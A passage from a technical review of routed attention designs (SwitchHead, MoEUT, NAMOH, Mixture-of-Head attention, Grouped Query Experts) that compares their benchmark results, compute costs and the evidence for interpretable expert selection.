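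In SwitchHead, we can find the equivalent by substituting the first equation above into the second. The contribution that source j makes to destination i through one head is

$$A_{ij}\,x_j\,C_{ij},\qquad C_{ij}=\sum_{e\in S_j}\sum_{f\in D_i} g^{\text{src}}_{j,e}\,g^{\text{dst}}_{i,f}\;W_V^{e}W_O^{f}$$

So the effective value-output circuit C is a weighted sum over pairs of one value expert and one output expert. With E = 5, a head has 25 possible pairs. If each router selects two experts, as in MoEUT, four pairs are active for any given source and destination.

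For example, suppose the source token selects value experts 1 and 3 with gate weights 0.9 and 0.5, and the destination selects output experts 2 and 5 with weights 0.8 and 0.4. The pair (1, 2) has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, (1, 5) has 0.36, (3, 2) has 0.40 and (3, 5) has 0.20. These weights add up to 1.68. Sigmoid scores need not add up to one, so the routers set how strongly the head copies as well as what it copies.

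The same head can therefore copy different things depending on the kinds of token it copies from and to. A full description of what it copies has to cover the pairs of value and output experts and when the routers choose them. Activation patching also needs care, because replacing a source token's vector changes the information the head reads and may also change which value experts process it. Either change could cause a difference in the output.

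This flexibility could make some heads easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues' head for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay". A SwitchHead head could use one output expert at "in" to raise the probability of "mind" and another at "at" to raise the probability of "bay". Someone who looked up which expert was selected at each word would then see two separate rules instead of one rule with a mistake in it.

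But the 25 pairs are far from independent, because only ten matrices produce them. Changing one value expert changes five pairs. The head also averages the values from all source tokens before any output expert acts, so an output expert can treat digits differently from brackets only if the value vectors distinguish them. All the pairs in a head also share one attention pattern. If two tasks require attention to different tokens from the same destination, the head has to mix them in that pattern, or the model has to use another head.

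A dense layer with ten heads has ten value matrices and ten output matrices, which form ten fixed pairs. A SwitchHead layer with two heads, each with five value experts and five output experts, also has ten of each matrix type, but they form 50 possible pairs to inspect. It has two attention patterns instead of ten. Because the query-key circuits stay fixed, it is easier to study where a head attends than what it copies.

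### Which projections need experts

Csordás and colleagues tested every combination of routed and fixed projections in models with 47 million parameters. They kept the number of parameters roughly equal because adding experts can otherwise make up for a weak method. The SwitchHead models had two heads, with five experts for each routed projection. All the models were versions of Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also read from the previous chunk of text. The table gives some of their results on WikiText-103, where lower perplexity is better.

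| Projections with experts | Heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output | 2 | 12.27 |
| Output | 2 | 12.30 |
| None (dense) | 10 | 12.31 |
| Value | 2 | 12.45 |
| All four | 2 | 12.57 |
| None (dense) | 2 | 12.74 |
| Query | 2 | 12.75 |
| Key | 2 | 12.79 |
| Query and key | 2 | 12.90 |

Most of the improvement comes from the output experts. Routing only the output projection closes the whole performance gap between the dense models with two and ten heads. Query and key experts reduce performance, presumably because they use parameters that would help more elsewhere. Since the query and key projections determine the attention pattern, the results suggest that a small model needs only a few attention patterns if it can process the information they gather in many ways.

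Csordás and colleagues chose the version with value and output experts for the rest of the paper. Its perplexity is only 0.03 lower than that of the version with only output experts, which is too small a difference to be good evidence that value experts help. Another table reports SwitchHead's perplexity as 12.31 instead of 12.27 on the same dataset, with the same parameter count and amount of computation, and that difference is larger than the 0.03 lead. The value experts may therefore add little or nothing at this size.

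The simpler version would clearly be easier to interpret. With a single value matrix, each head would have five pairs to describe instead of 25, and only the destination token would determine which of them are active. This simplification apparently causes almost no loss in quality, but it is unclear whether this holds for larger models, since the comparison of all the combinations covers only the 47-million-parameter models.

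### Computation and memory

A dense model with two heads saves no arithmetic if it has to keep the same number of parameters, because each head must then be five times as wide. SwitchHead avoids this by putting the extra parameters into experts, most of which do not run for a given token. For T tokens, residual vectors of length d_model and a context C times as long as the current chunk, the count that Csordás and colleagues give for the multiply-accumulate operations of one layer simplifies to

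$$2HT\,d_{\text{head}}\big[\,d_{\text{model}}+K(d_{\text{model}}+1)+CT+C\,d_{\text{model}}\,\big]$$

Inside the brackets, the first term covers the queries and keys, the second covers the value and output experts, the third covers computing and applying the attention patterns, and the last covers the encoding of positions. The total number of experts, E, does not appear, and the number of active experts, K, affects only the second term. The third term dominates for long texts because, once multiplied by the T outside the brackets, it grows with the square of T. SwitchHead reduces this term by using fewer heads.

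The SwitchHead paper also tests its own version of Mixture of Attention Heads, with both softmax and sigmoid scores. The table below shows some of the results for models with 47 million parameters on WikiText-103. The last two columns are for one attention layer.

| Model | Active heads | Perplexity | MACs | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Attention Heads, sigmoid | 8 | 12.13 | 390.2M | 2.6M |
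| Mixture of Attention Heads, sigmoid | 6 | 12.16 | 306.8M | 1.9M |
| SwitchHead | 2 | 12.27 | 170.4M | 0.8M |
| Dense | 10 | 12.31 | 453.4M | 3.5M |
| Mixture of Attention Heads, sigmoid | 4 | 12.39 | 223.5M | 1.3M |
| Mixture of Attention Heads, softmax | 4 | 12.60 | 223.5M | 1.3M |
| Mixture of Attention Heads, sigmoid | 2 | 12.65 | 140.1M | 0.7M |

SwitchHead beats the four-head version of Mixture of Attention Heads with less computation and memory. Selecting six or eight whole heads gave better predictions than SwitchHead but used about twice the computation. The comparison with softmax scores may be unfair to Mixture of Attention Heads, because Csordás and colleagues took the strengths of its training penalties from the original paper and did not tune them for the new setting. Using eight heads instead of four made the softmax version worse, which suggests that the settings were poor.

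At a larger scale, SwitchHead again roughly matched the dense model. A 262-million-parameter SwitchHead model trained on C4, a large collection of web text, had a perplexity of 16.38, against 16.58 for the dense model. It used 44% as much computation and 27% as much memory as the dense model.

Both percentages cover only the attention layers. Most of the memory is used for attention patterns, which FlashAttention, a widely used way of running attention, already avoids storing. In practice, the whole training pipeline ran about 1.5 times as fast.

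On peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, the 262-million-parameter SwitchHead was also close to the dense model, though slightly worse, at 9.86 against 9.78. When Csordás and colleagues replaced the position encoding in Transformer-XL with the rotary encoding common in later models, SwitchHead still did slightly better than the dense model at both sizes they tried.

SwitchHead also combines its routed attention with routed feed-forward layers in a model called SwitchAll. With 47 million parameters, SwitchAll had lower perplexity than the dense model on all three datasets (12.17 against 12.32 on WikiText-103, 22.09 against 22.63 on C4, and 12.56 against 12.83 on peS2o). At about 260 million parameters, its perplexity was lower on C4 but slightly higher on the other two. Routing attention and routing feed-forward layers therefore seem compatible, although a model that does both has many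 more expert selections to interpret.

### Expert choices on nested lists

Csordás and colleagues trained small models on ListOps, a task of evaluating nested lists of operations, to see how SwitchHead uses its heads. They chose it because small algorithmic tasks tend to be easier to interpret than language. For example, the answer to [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0] is 9, because the inner list gives 4 and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. Tokens in these models can attend both forwards and backwards across the whole expression.

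A dense model with six layers and eight heads per layer reached about 95% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, as did a SwitchHead model with two heads and the same number of parameters. A dense model with two heads levelled off at about 80%. On this task, experts inside two heads can make up for six missing heads.

Csordás and colleagues first compared where the two successful models attend. For each layer, they plotted the highest attention weight across heads for each pair of tokens. The plots looked similar, which they took as a sign that SwitchHead is less redundant but no less expressive.

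That reading is plausible, but taking the maximum discards information about which head does what. If eight dense heads do eight separate jobs and each SwitchHead head does four of them, the two plots could look much the same even though the SwitchHead heads would be more polysemantic. If several dense heads duplicate each other instead, SwitchHead could do the same work without giving any head more jobs. Removing heads from the dense model one at a time, then in groups, would help distinguish these cases.

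Csordás and colleagues write that the expert selections can often be interpreted. They illustrate this in the main text with one head in layer 3 and refer to an appendix for the others. This head selects different output experts for different operations, and different value experts for digits and closing parentheses. Its attention pattern seems to spread information about neighbouring runs of numbers.

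This division makes sense for the task. A digit is an input to an operation, and a closing parenthesis marks the end of an inner list, so the model could naturally store that list's result there. Csordás and colleagues describe when the experts run but not what their matrices do, so how the experts use these tokens is speculation. One value expert could extract raw digits while another extracts finished results, and the output experts could prepare them for MAX, MIN or another operation. The pairs of value and output experts would then give the model one rule for passing a digit to MAX and another for passing an inner result to MAX.

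ListOps is also an unusually easy test. Its vocabulary is tiny, and digits, operations and parentheses are so different that even a router with random weights might send them to different experts. Csordás and colleagues did not try such a router. The result shows that SwitchHead's selections can be readable, but it is little evidence of how often they are in a language model, where one token can play many roles.

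They found the attention patterns of the 47-million-parameter language models hard to interpret, although the patterns in SwitchHead and the dense model looked similar. Both models had induction heads and heads whose attention maps show vertical lines, meaning that many destination tokens attend to the same few source tokens. They reported no comparable division of labour between the experts in the language model.

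An induction head has to attend to the right token and then copy it. In SwitchHead, attention is as easy to check as in a dense model, because each head has a fixed query-key circuit. Copying is harder to check, because the head might copy well with some pairs of experts and badly with others, or the same attention pattern might serve another purpose at some destination tokens. Csordás and colleagues identified these heads by their attention patterns, so we don't know whether they copy consistently.

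All of this is the description test, done by eye. SwitchHead does not use its descriptions to predict selections on new expressions, check whether an expert has only one function, remove an expert from a trained model, or compare circuit sizes. Its comparison of routed projections, sometimes called an ablation, is between different models trained from scratch, so it can't show what an expert does in a finished model.

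ListOps would make the missing ablation test easy to run, because the model has only six layers and researchers can generate unlimited expressions with matched length and nesting depth. If an output expert specializes in MAX, switching it off should reduce accuracy on expressions that contain MAX but barely affect those that use only MIN. Researchers could also swap the value experts used for digits with those used for parentheses to test whether the difference between them matters. A head that passed both tests would provide much better evidence of specialization than readable gate weights.

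### What later work found

MoEUT is the most direct continuation of SwitchHead. It combines SwitchHead attention with routed feed-forward layers and a small group of layers that the model applies repeatedly. The largest version has about one billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 10.90 on C4, against 11.15 for a dense model of the same size. This result shows that SwitchHead attention can work in a larger model, but not how much of the improvement comes from the attention.

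The design makes the attention experts harder to describe. In the version with 243 million parameters, each head has ten value experts and ten output experts, which makes 100 possible pairs. The model has 18 layers but only two sets of layer weights, so it uses each head nine times for every token. The same expert may do different things in early and late layers.

MoEUT also adds a balancing penalty to the attention experts, which the original SwitchHead lacked. The penalty averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in each text sequence and discourages averages that are uneven across experts. This discourages experts that are useful only for certain kinds of text. For example, an expert for Python code should be idle throughout a novel, but the penalty favours using it there too. The penalty has a small weight of 0.001, and Csordás, Irie and colleagues do not report how it affects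 what the attention experts learn. Their analysis of expert selection covers only the feed-forward layers.

Yang, Wang and Li (2025), in *UMoE*, retrained SwitchHead as a baseline for their own design. Csordás and colleagues had kept the number of parameters fixed and tried to reduce computation, but Yang and colleagues gave the routed models more parameters than the dense one and compared them at similar amounts of computation. With about 530 million parameters, SwitchHead had a perplexity of 22.91 on educational web text, while Mixture of Attention Heads scored 22.28 and a model with routed feed-forward layers scored 21.19. The dense model, with 134 million parameters, scored 25.79.

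SwitchHead did worse than Mixture of Attention Heads in that comparison despite using more computation. But when Yang and colleagues ran more experts in both models, SwitchHead did better, scoring 21.57 against 22.00 with about 5% more computation. It also did better at 3.7 billion parameters, scoring 16.48 against 16.72. The model with routed feed-forward layers beat both designs each time. These results give developers little reason to put extra parameters into SwitchHead experts, which may be one reason so few people have studied them. Yang and colleagues analysed only their own model's experts.

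In *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, Fu, Wang and Li (2026) presented a different solution to the problem that led to SwitchHead. Their design, NAMOH, uses a router to select whole heads for each token, and the choice applies to the token both as a source and as a destination. If the router assigns "Paris" to heads 2 and 7, the model computes its queries, keys and values only for those two heads. A later token can attend to "Paris" only if the router also assigns that token to head 2 or head 7. Each head therefore works on a shorter sequence containing only the tokens assigned to it.

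With 32 heads and eight active per token, the model stores a quarter as many keys and values as a dense model with 32 heads. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each head stores keys and values for about a quarter of the tokens, so the eight active heads together read about a sixteenth as many as the dense model would. In experiments with models of 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found that NAMOH can be more accurate than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

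NAMOH also restores a fixed value-output circuit to each head, so researchers can again find what a head copies in a single pair of matrices. The router's record is more informative as well. In SwitchHead, any destination can read from any earlier source through every head, and the record shows only how the head processes the information. In NAMOH, the record also shows which tokens have no selected head in common, and no information can pass directly between those tokens in that layer. If each token selected eight of 32 heads at random, about 7% of token pairs would share no head. For the other pairs, researchers would only need to examine the heads that both tokens selected, about two on average.

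## Mixture-of-Head attention: adding a router to existing heads

NAMOH extends a simpler design, Mixture-of-Head attention (MoH), which Jin and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. An MoH layer has the same heads as an ordinary attention layer, plus a router that turns some of them off for each token. Developers can therefore add MoH to an already trained model, as Jin and colleagues did with LLaMA3-8B, an open language model from Meta. Each head in the original model has a counterpart in the routed one, so researchers could check whether routing changed what the head does.

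MoH is easy to confuse with Mixture of Attention Heads, the 2022 design. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes MoH under that name. The older design can select from more heads than an ordinary layer has, and all its heads share the same keys and values. MoH adds no heads, and in its basic form each head has its own keys and values.

### Shared heads and two-stage gate weights

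Jin and colleagues suspected that some heads do work that every token needs, such as applying rules of grammar. They therefore had some heads, called shared heads, run for every token, and let the router choose K of the others, called routed heads. Concentrating the common work in the shared heads should make the routed heads less likely to duplicate it. Grouped Query Experts, a later design, also has a head that runs for every token.

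Three softmax functions set the gate weights. One divides weight among the shared heads, another divides it among the routed heads, and the third decides how much each of the two groups gets. For token t with vector x_t,

$$g_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\,\mathrm{softmax}(x_tW_s)_i & \text{if head } i \text{ is shared}\\ \alpha_2\,\mathrm{softmax}(x_tW_r)_i & \text{if head } i \text{ is routed and selected}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad [\alpha_1,\alpha_2]=\mathrm{softmax}(x_tW_h)$$

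Shared heads are always on, but the router can still greatly reduce their gate weights. Suppose a layer has two shared heads and four routed heads, and K is 2. For one token, the shared heads have softmax scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the routed heads have 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the group weights are 0.6 for shared and 0.4 for routed. The shared heads then get gate weights of 0.36 and 0.24, the first two routed heads get 0.20 and 0.12, and the other two are off. For another token with the same scores but group weights of 0.2 for shared and 0.8 for routed, the shared heads would get only 0.12 and 0.08, while the selected routed heads would get 0.40 and 0.24.

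MoH does not rescale the weights of the selected heads to make up for the skipped ones, so it does not need the detached denominator that Zhang and colleagues used to train the scores of skipped heads. Jin and colleagues also add a load-balancing loss for the routed heads only, with a weight of 0.01.

Under this formula, a token's gate weights add up to at most one, whereas in an ordinary layer with six heads they add up to six. A model trained from scratch can compensate by learning larger value or output matrices, but an already trained model would need a lot of further training to do so, which matters for the LLaMA3-8B conversion.

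*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* classifies MoH as a change to how a layer combines its heads' results, separate from the choice of which earlier tokens to read. Fu and colleagues point out in the NAMOH paper that MoH heads keep keys and values for the whole text, including tokens where their output is turned off. A head might therefore get most of its information from names even if its output is never turned on at a name.

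### Results on images and small language models

Jin and colleagues tested MoH on image classification, image generation and language modelling. In the image tasks, each token is a small patch of an image. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for the image generators, where it shows FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

| Model | Dense | MoH, 90% of heads | MoH, 75% | MoH, 50% |
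|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, small | 84.7 | – | 84.6 | – |
| Image classifier, base | 84.8 | – | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Image generator, small (FID) | 68.40 | 67.25 | 69.42 | – |
| Image generator, base (FID) | 43.47 | 43.40 | 43.61 | – |
| Image generator, large (FID) | 23.33 | 23.17 | 24.29 | – |
| Language model, 186M parameters, 100B tokens | 43.9 | – | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| Language model, 881M parameters, 100B tokens | 47.4 | – | 47.8 | 47.2 |
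| Language model, 881M parameters, 200B tokens | 47.9 | – | 48.5 | 47.5 |

The classifiers lose almost no accuracy with half or three-quarters of their heads active. The image generators slightly beat the dense models with 90% of their heads active but do worse with 75%. Jin and colleagues suggest that generating an image depends on fine relationships between pixels, so the model needs more of its heads. Their largest generator, trained for 7 million steps with 90% of its heads active, reached an FID of 8.56, against 9.62 for the dense model.

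The language models' gains are less convincing than their average scores suggest. Each average covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the other five, the dense 881-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens and its MoH counterpart using 75% of its heads have the same average, 51.6. TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure here because, as Jin and colleagues note, their larger models generally score lower on it than their smaller ones. Without TruthfulQA, the smallest MoH model still leads its dense counterpart by about one point when it uses half its heads. Jin and colleagues suggest that using fewer heads helps prevent overfitting when both the model and the dataset are small.

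They also tested the parts of the design separately in shorter training runs of the small image classifier, with 75% of the heads active. With only routed heads, accuracy was 75.6%. Making some heads shared raised it to 78.3%, and two-stage gate weights raised it to 78.6%. The number of shared heads hardly mattered, with accuracy staying between 78.4% and 78.6% as they went from 14% to 74% of the active heads.

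At the upper end of that range, more than half of all the heads are always on, and the router chooses a little under half of the rest. The classifier's accuracy did not measurably drop when the router had so much less to choose. The obvious next experiment would make all the active heads shared and leave out the others for every token. If that model also scored about 78.5%, choosing heads separately for each token would be adding very little to accuracy, and there would be little reason to expect the router's choices to be meaningful.

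In the NAMOH paper, Fu and colleagues also found that shared heads help. Adding four shared heads that attend only to the latest 128 tokens raised the average over ten benchmarks to 42.9, compared with 39.8 to 41.2 for versions without them. This comparison favours the shared heads because they were added to the eight routed heads that each token already uses. Shared heads that attend to the whole text did no better, so Fu and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from reliable access to nearby tokens. That role is more specific than the "common knowledge" that Jin and colleagues had in mind. But shared heads may do something different in MoH, because nearby tokens are easier to miss in NAMOH, where a token can attend to its neighbour only through a head that both use.

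### Converting LLaMA3-8B

LLaMA3-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 key and value heads, so each run of four consecutive query heads shares the same keys and values (*LLaMA-MoE v2*, 2024). The LLaMA-MoE v2 project converted this model by grouping neighbouring heads into experts, and it turned the feed-forward layers into experts too. Jin and colleagues converted the same model but kept the heads separate and left the feed-forward layers unchanged.

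They made the first 16 heads in each layer shared. The order of heads in a trained model is arbitrary, so there is no reason to think these 16 do more general work than the others. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, instead chose heads by measuring how active each one was. They fine-tuned existing models to use their heads more evenly, but exempted the most active heads from the balancing penalty to preserve what those heads had learned.

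With 75% of the heads active, a typical token uses the 16 shared heads and 8 of the 16 routed heads. The routed heads fall into four groups. Heads in the same group share keys and values, which limits how much they can differ, as in Mixture of Attention Heads.

A new router with random weights would have damaged the trained model, so Jin and colleagues used one with no weights of its own. It scores each head by the length of the head's query vector:

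$$s_{t,h}=\lVert x_tW_Q^h\rVert_2=\sqrt{x_tW_Q^h\,(W_Q^h)^{\top}x_t^{\top}}$$

This rule makes some sense, because a longer query sharpens the attention pattern. If a head gives two source tokens weights in the ratio 2 to 1, doubling the query's length changes the ratio to 4 to 1. The router therefore tends to pick heads that weight some source tokens much more heavily than others, although the lengths of the keys matter too. But heads in ordinary models often send surplus attention to the first token in the text, whose value vector is close to zero, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues describe. A head with a long query could do this and be selected while adding almost nothing to the output.

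The rule helps interpretability because researchers can calculate from the query matrix which directions in the residual stream lead to a high score. But it also ties head selection to attention. To make a head run more often on dates, training has to lengthen its queries at dates, which also sharpens the head's attention there unless the added part of the query doesn't affect its dot products with the keys. With a separate router, training could change selection and attention independently.

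Jin and colleagues also fixed the gate weight of every selected head at 1, because fractional weights changed the layer's output too much. During training, they passed the gradient for this weight to the head's real-valued score, so the model could still learn which heads to select. The converted model therefore calculates attention as a dense model does, except that each token uses only some of the heads.

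Jin and colleagues first enlarged the dense model's vocabulary to improve its Chinese, then trained it on 300 billion tokens of their own data. Next, they added routing and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. The routed model recovered more than 95% of the original model's performance within the first 10 billion of those tokens. By the end of training, it averaged 64.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the original LLaMA3-8B.

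Four benchmarks account for this gain. Scores rose by 13.7 points on CMMLU and 9.2 on CEVAL, both in Chinese, 8.6 on TruthfulQA, and 7.4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the other ten benchmarks, the converted model is about 0.6 points worse on average. This looks more like an effect of the new training data than of routing. The paper's appendix gives the dense model's scores at the end of the first stage, so readers can check this.

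| Benchmark | Original LLaMA3-8B | Dense, after first stage | Converted to MoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 50.7 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 49.5 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.4 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.2 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 31.5 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 62.3 | 64.3 | 64.2 |

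The last row covers the 13 benchmarks for which all three models have scores. The whole improvement appeared before Jin and colleagues added the router. They report averages of 64.7 for the dense model and 64.8 for the converted one, over a slightly different set of 14 benchmarks that replaces CEVAL with an easy science test.

The conversion usefully let each token skip a quarter of the heads with almost no loss in average accuracy, but it did not make the model better. The size of the loss is uncertain because the converted model was trained on 100 billion more tokens than the dense one. A dense model trained on the same extra data might have scored higher. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the losses in Chinese and maths and attribute them to forgetting, since the model had acquired much of its ability in both during the fairly short first stage. Skipping heads could also be responsible, and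 only a dense model trained on the same extra data could separate the two explanations.

### Charts of which heads run

Most of the interpretability evidence for MoH consists of head-load charts, which show how often each head runs on different kinds of input. Jin and colleagues found that the loads vary noticeably between classes of image and between language tasks, and that charts for the converted LLaMA3-8B look similar to those for language models trained with MoH from the start. They conclude that MoH assigns heads to the kinds of task they suit. The NAMOH paper includes a similar chart of one layer for tests of general knowledge, maths, common sense and programming. Most heads run for roughly 25% of tokens, with clear differences between tasks, which Fu and colleagues say suggests "task-dependent specialization".

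Such differences can appear even if no head specialises in a task. Suppose a head runs on 80% of digits and 45% of other tokens. In maths problems where a fifth of the tokens are digits, its load is 52%. In stories where digits make up 1% of the tokens, its load is about 45%. The chart would make the head look specialised for maths, although the router responds only to digits. The chart also would not show whether the head does arithmetic, copies numbers, or attends to the start of the text and does nothing. Feed-forward routers produce similar patterns by domain, and the same caution applies to them.

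The charts also lack a baseline such as the random router described earlier. The converted model would have been well suited to one because its router needs no training. A baseline could be made by running the original LLaMA3-8B, measuring the lengths of its query vectors and working out which heads the rule would have picked. If those picks already differ by task, similar differences in the converted model are not evidence that it learned to assign heads to tasks during the conversion.

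The load-balancing loss also makes it harder to tell whether heads specialise. Fu, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters, with and without a penalty on uneven use of the heads. These models have no router, so the researchers measured a head's activity by how little of its attention went to a token, or a built-in placeholder, that contributes nothing. Without the penalty, the same few heads were active on every dataset; adding it spread activity more evenly across the heads and made it differ between datasets. The penalty may have helped the heads to specialise, but heads that it makes more active are likely to be more active on some datasets than on others even if they do nothing distinctive there.

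A heavily used component may also have no detectable effect on the output. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied models in which each layer chooses how much to read from the outputs of earlier layers. In the trained model, one of four kinds of source received a substantial share of the weight, yet ablations showed no causal role for it. The paper also loaded an ordinary pretrained model into the same routing code. The routing weights looked orderly, with an average of 84% going to the most recent source, but they only reproduced a preference for recent layers built into the code. MoH's heads need the same kind of check.

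Jin and colleagues also charted the gate weights and found that the shared heads' weights vary more between classes or tasks than the routed heads' weights do. They explain that routed heads can adapt by turning on and off, while shared heads can adapt only by changing strength. A load chart can therefore miss much of what the router does, because it always shows a shared head at 100%. The converted LLaMA3-8B avoids this problem because every active head has a gate weight of 1.

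Their best evidence that the heads differ from one another comes from a direct comparison. They measured how much the attention patterns of two heads, A and A′, overlap:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A-A'\rVert_1$$

If one head splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two tokens and another splits it 0.5 to 0.5, their similarity is 0.8. Average similarity fell from 0.52 with ordinary attention to 0.40 with MoH in the image classifier, and from 0.48 to 0.43 in the language model. The heads' outputs also became less alike. MoH seems to reduce duplication between heads, though only slightly in the language model's attention patterns. Less duplication doesn't mean each head has a single job, because two heads can have very different patterns while each does several unrelated things.

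Jin and colleagues argue that routed heads specialise because each one trains on only part of the data. Each head does train on only some of the destination tokens, but these subsets overlap heavily between heads when half or more of the heads run for each token. A head's key and value matrices also learn from source tokens for which the router did not select that head.

### Comparing the same heads before and after routing

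The converted model allows a much better experiment than a model that learns to route from scratch, because each head can be compared with its earlier version. Head 20 of layer 10, for example, starts with the weights of the same head in the dense model. Researchers could pick heads that do several jobs in the dense model, convert the model, and see whether each head still does all of them or some have moved to neighbouring heads. They would need to compare attention patterns and value-output circuits, then use activation patching to check whether the model's answers still depend on the head in the same cases. Heads also change during ordinary training, so a dense model trained on the same 100 billion tokens would be needed as a control.

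Conversion should also make ablation more reliable. Setting a head's output to zero in a dense model creates a condition that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from losing the head's contribution. In the converted model, routed heads are off for about half of all tokens, and their gate weights are 0 or 1, so switching one off by hand has exactly the same effect as the router switching it off. Researchers could also replace the head with the next one in the router's ranking to keep the number of active heads the same.

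Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the converted LLaMA3-8B. Jin and colleagues have released its weights but not the training code, which builds on another project's unreleased code. The right "before" model is the version from the end of the first stage, but their model page doesn't list it. The original LLaMA3-8B is a poor substitute because Jin and colleagues trained it on another 300 billion tokens and gave it a new vocabulary before converting it.

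The closest published work is by Fu, Zeng and colleagues, who mapped the activity of every head in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, before and after fine-tuning with their balancing penalty. When the penalty covered all the heads, the dominant ones stayed highly active and nearly all the others became highly active too. Exempting the most active heads spread activity more evenly among the rest, and the model averaged 76.0 on six reasoning benchmarks, against 74.3 after fine-tuning without the penalty. Training can therefore change how much a model uses its existing heads without hurting its performance, but the maps record only activity, so they don't show whether a head that became more active gained a new function or performs its old one more.

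## Grouped Query Experts, UMoE and Mixture of Sparse Attention

The LLaMA3-8B conversion had to work with heads that share keys and values in groups of four. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models now use this kind of sharing, so a new routing method is easier to adopt if it works with grouped heads. Grouped Query Experts, from June 2026, does so by selecting among the heads within each group. Two designs from 2025 change more. UMoE lets attention and feed-forward layers use the same experts, and in Mixture of Sparse Attention each head selects its tokens.

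### Grouped-query attention and the key-value cache

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token can attend to everything before it. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. It reads the cache again for every new token, and both the size of the cache and the time needed to read it grow with the length of the text.

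*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the storage needed for keys and values in each layer. For T tokens and H heads with vectors of length d_head, ordinary attention stores 2·T·H·d_head numbers. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values across all query heads, which removes the factor H. This saves the most memory but can lower quality. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention as a compromise. It divides the query heads into G groups, each with one set of keys and values, and stores 2·T·G·d_head numbers.

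Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens needs a key-value cache of about 13 gigabytes. With separate keys and values for all 32 query heads, it would need about 52 gigabytes.

Having too few groups also has drawbacks. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) notes that larger groups make the heads' attention less diverse. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model's developers settled on four key-value heads because eight slowed the model too much when it served many users at once, and two gave poor benchmark results.

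*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that grouping also helps interpretability research, because there are fewer keys and values to analyse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models it studied, has four sets of keys and values per layer for 28 query heads. This does reduce the work on the source side, but each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own part of the output matrix, and seven heads share each value vector.

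### Choosing one query head in each group

*Grouped Query Experts* (Tripathi and Kumar, 2026) routes only the query heads. The keys and values are unchanged, so the key-value cache stays the same size. The main model has 16 query heads in eight groups of two. For each token, a router applies a softmax over the two heads in each group and runs the one with the higher score.

The layer places the eight selected outputs in eight slots, without multiplying them by gate weights. With only these slots, the router would be almost untrained, because no gradient from the prediction error would reach its scores. Tripathi and Kumar therefore add a ninth slot, which holds a weighted sum of the same eight outputs. The weights are the selected heads' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, and the gradient reaches the router through them. A tenth slot holds the output of a head that is always on, like the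 shared heads in MoH.

Cutting the output matrix into one block per slot shows what this does to the heads. If h_{t,g} is what the selected head in group g collects for token t, w_{t,g} is its weight in the sum, and s_t is the output of the always-on head, then

$$y_t=\sum_{g=1}^{8}h_{t,g}\left(W_O^{g}+w_{t,g}\,W_O^{\text{sum}}\right)+s_t\,W_O^{\text{shared}}$$

The output blocks belong to slots, so the two heads in a group share an output block as well as keys and values, and differ only in their query matrices. The router's choice therefore changes where the group attends but not what it copies, apart from the weight w. This weight can't vary much because the selected head in a pair always has a probability of at least 0.5, which keeps w between about 0.07 and 0.22. SwitchHead does the opposite, keeping the query-key circuits fixed and choosing what to copy.

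Tripathi and Kumar trained four models with about 250 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each and tested them on three benchmarks of common sense and school science.

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, all 16 heads | 41.31 | 61.36 | 64.90 | 55.86 |
| Slots scaled by router weights, no summed slot | 40.16 | 60.52 | 64.85 | 55.18 |
| Unscaled slots only | 40.66 | 60.56 | 65.07 | 55.43 |
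| Full method | 41.01 | 62.41 | 64.69 | 56.04 |

The full method matches the dense model while computing attention for 9 heads instead of 16. Tripathi and Kumar conclude that sparse routing works only with a proper training signal and an always-on head. The evidence for this is thin, because the four averages lie within 0.9 points of each other, each comes from a single training run, and the full method has the lowest score of the four on PIQA. The full method also adds the summed slot and the always-on head at the same time, so we can't tell which of them helped.

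In the model with only unscaled slots, the load-balancing loss alone trained the router, so the router had no training signal for matching heads to tokens. The model still came within 0.43 points of the dense model. The heads may have adapted to whatever tokens they received. If so, the choice between two heads in a group matters little to the output, which is also a concern with Mixture of Attention Heads.

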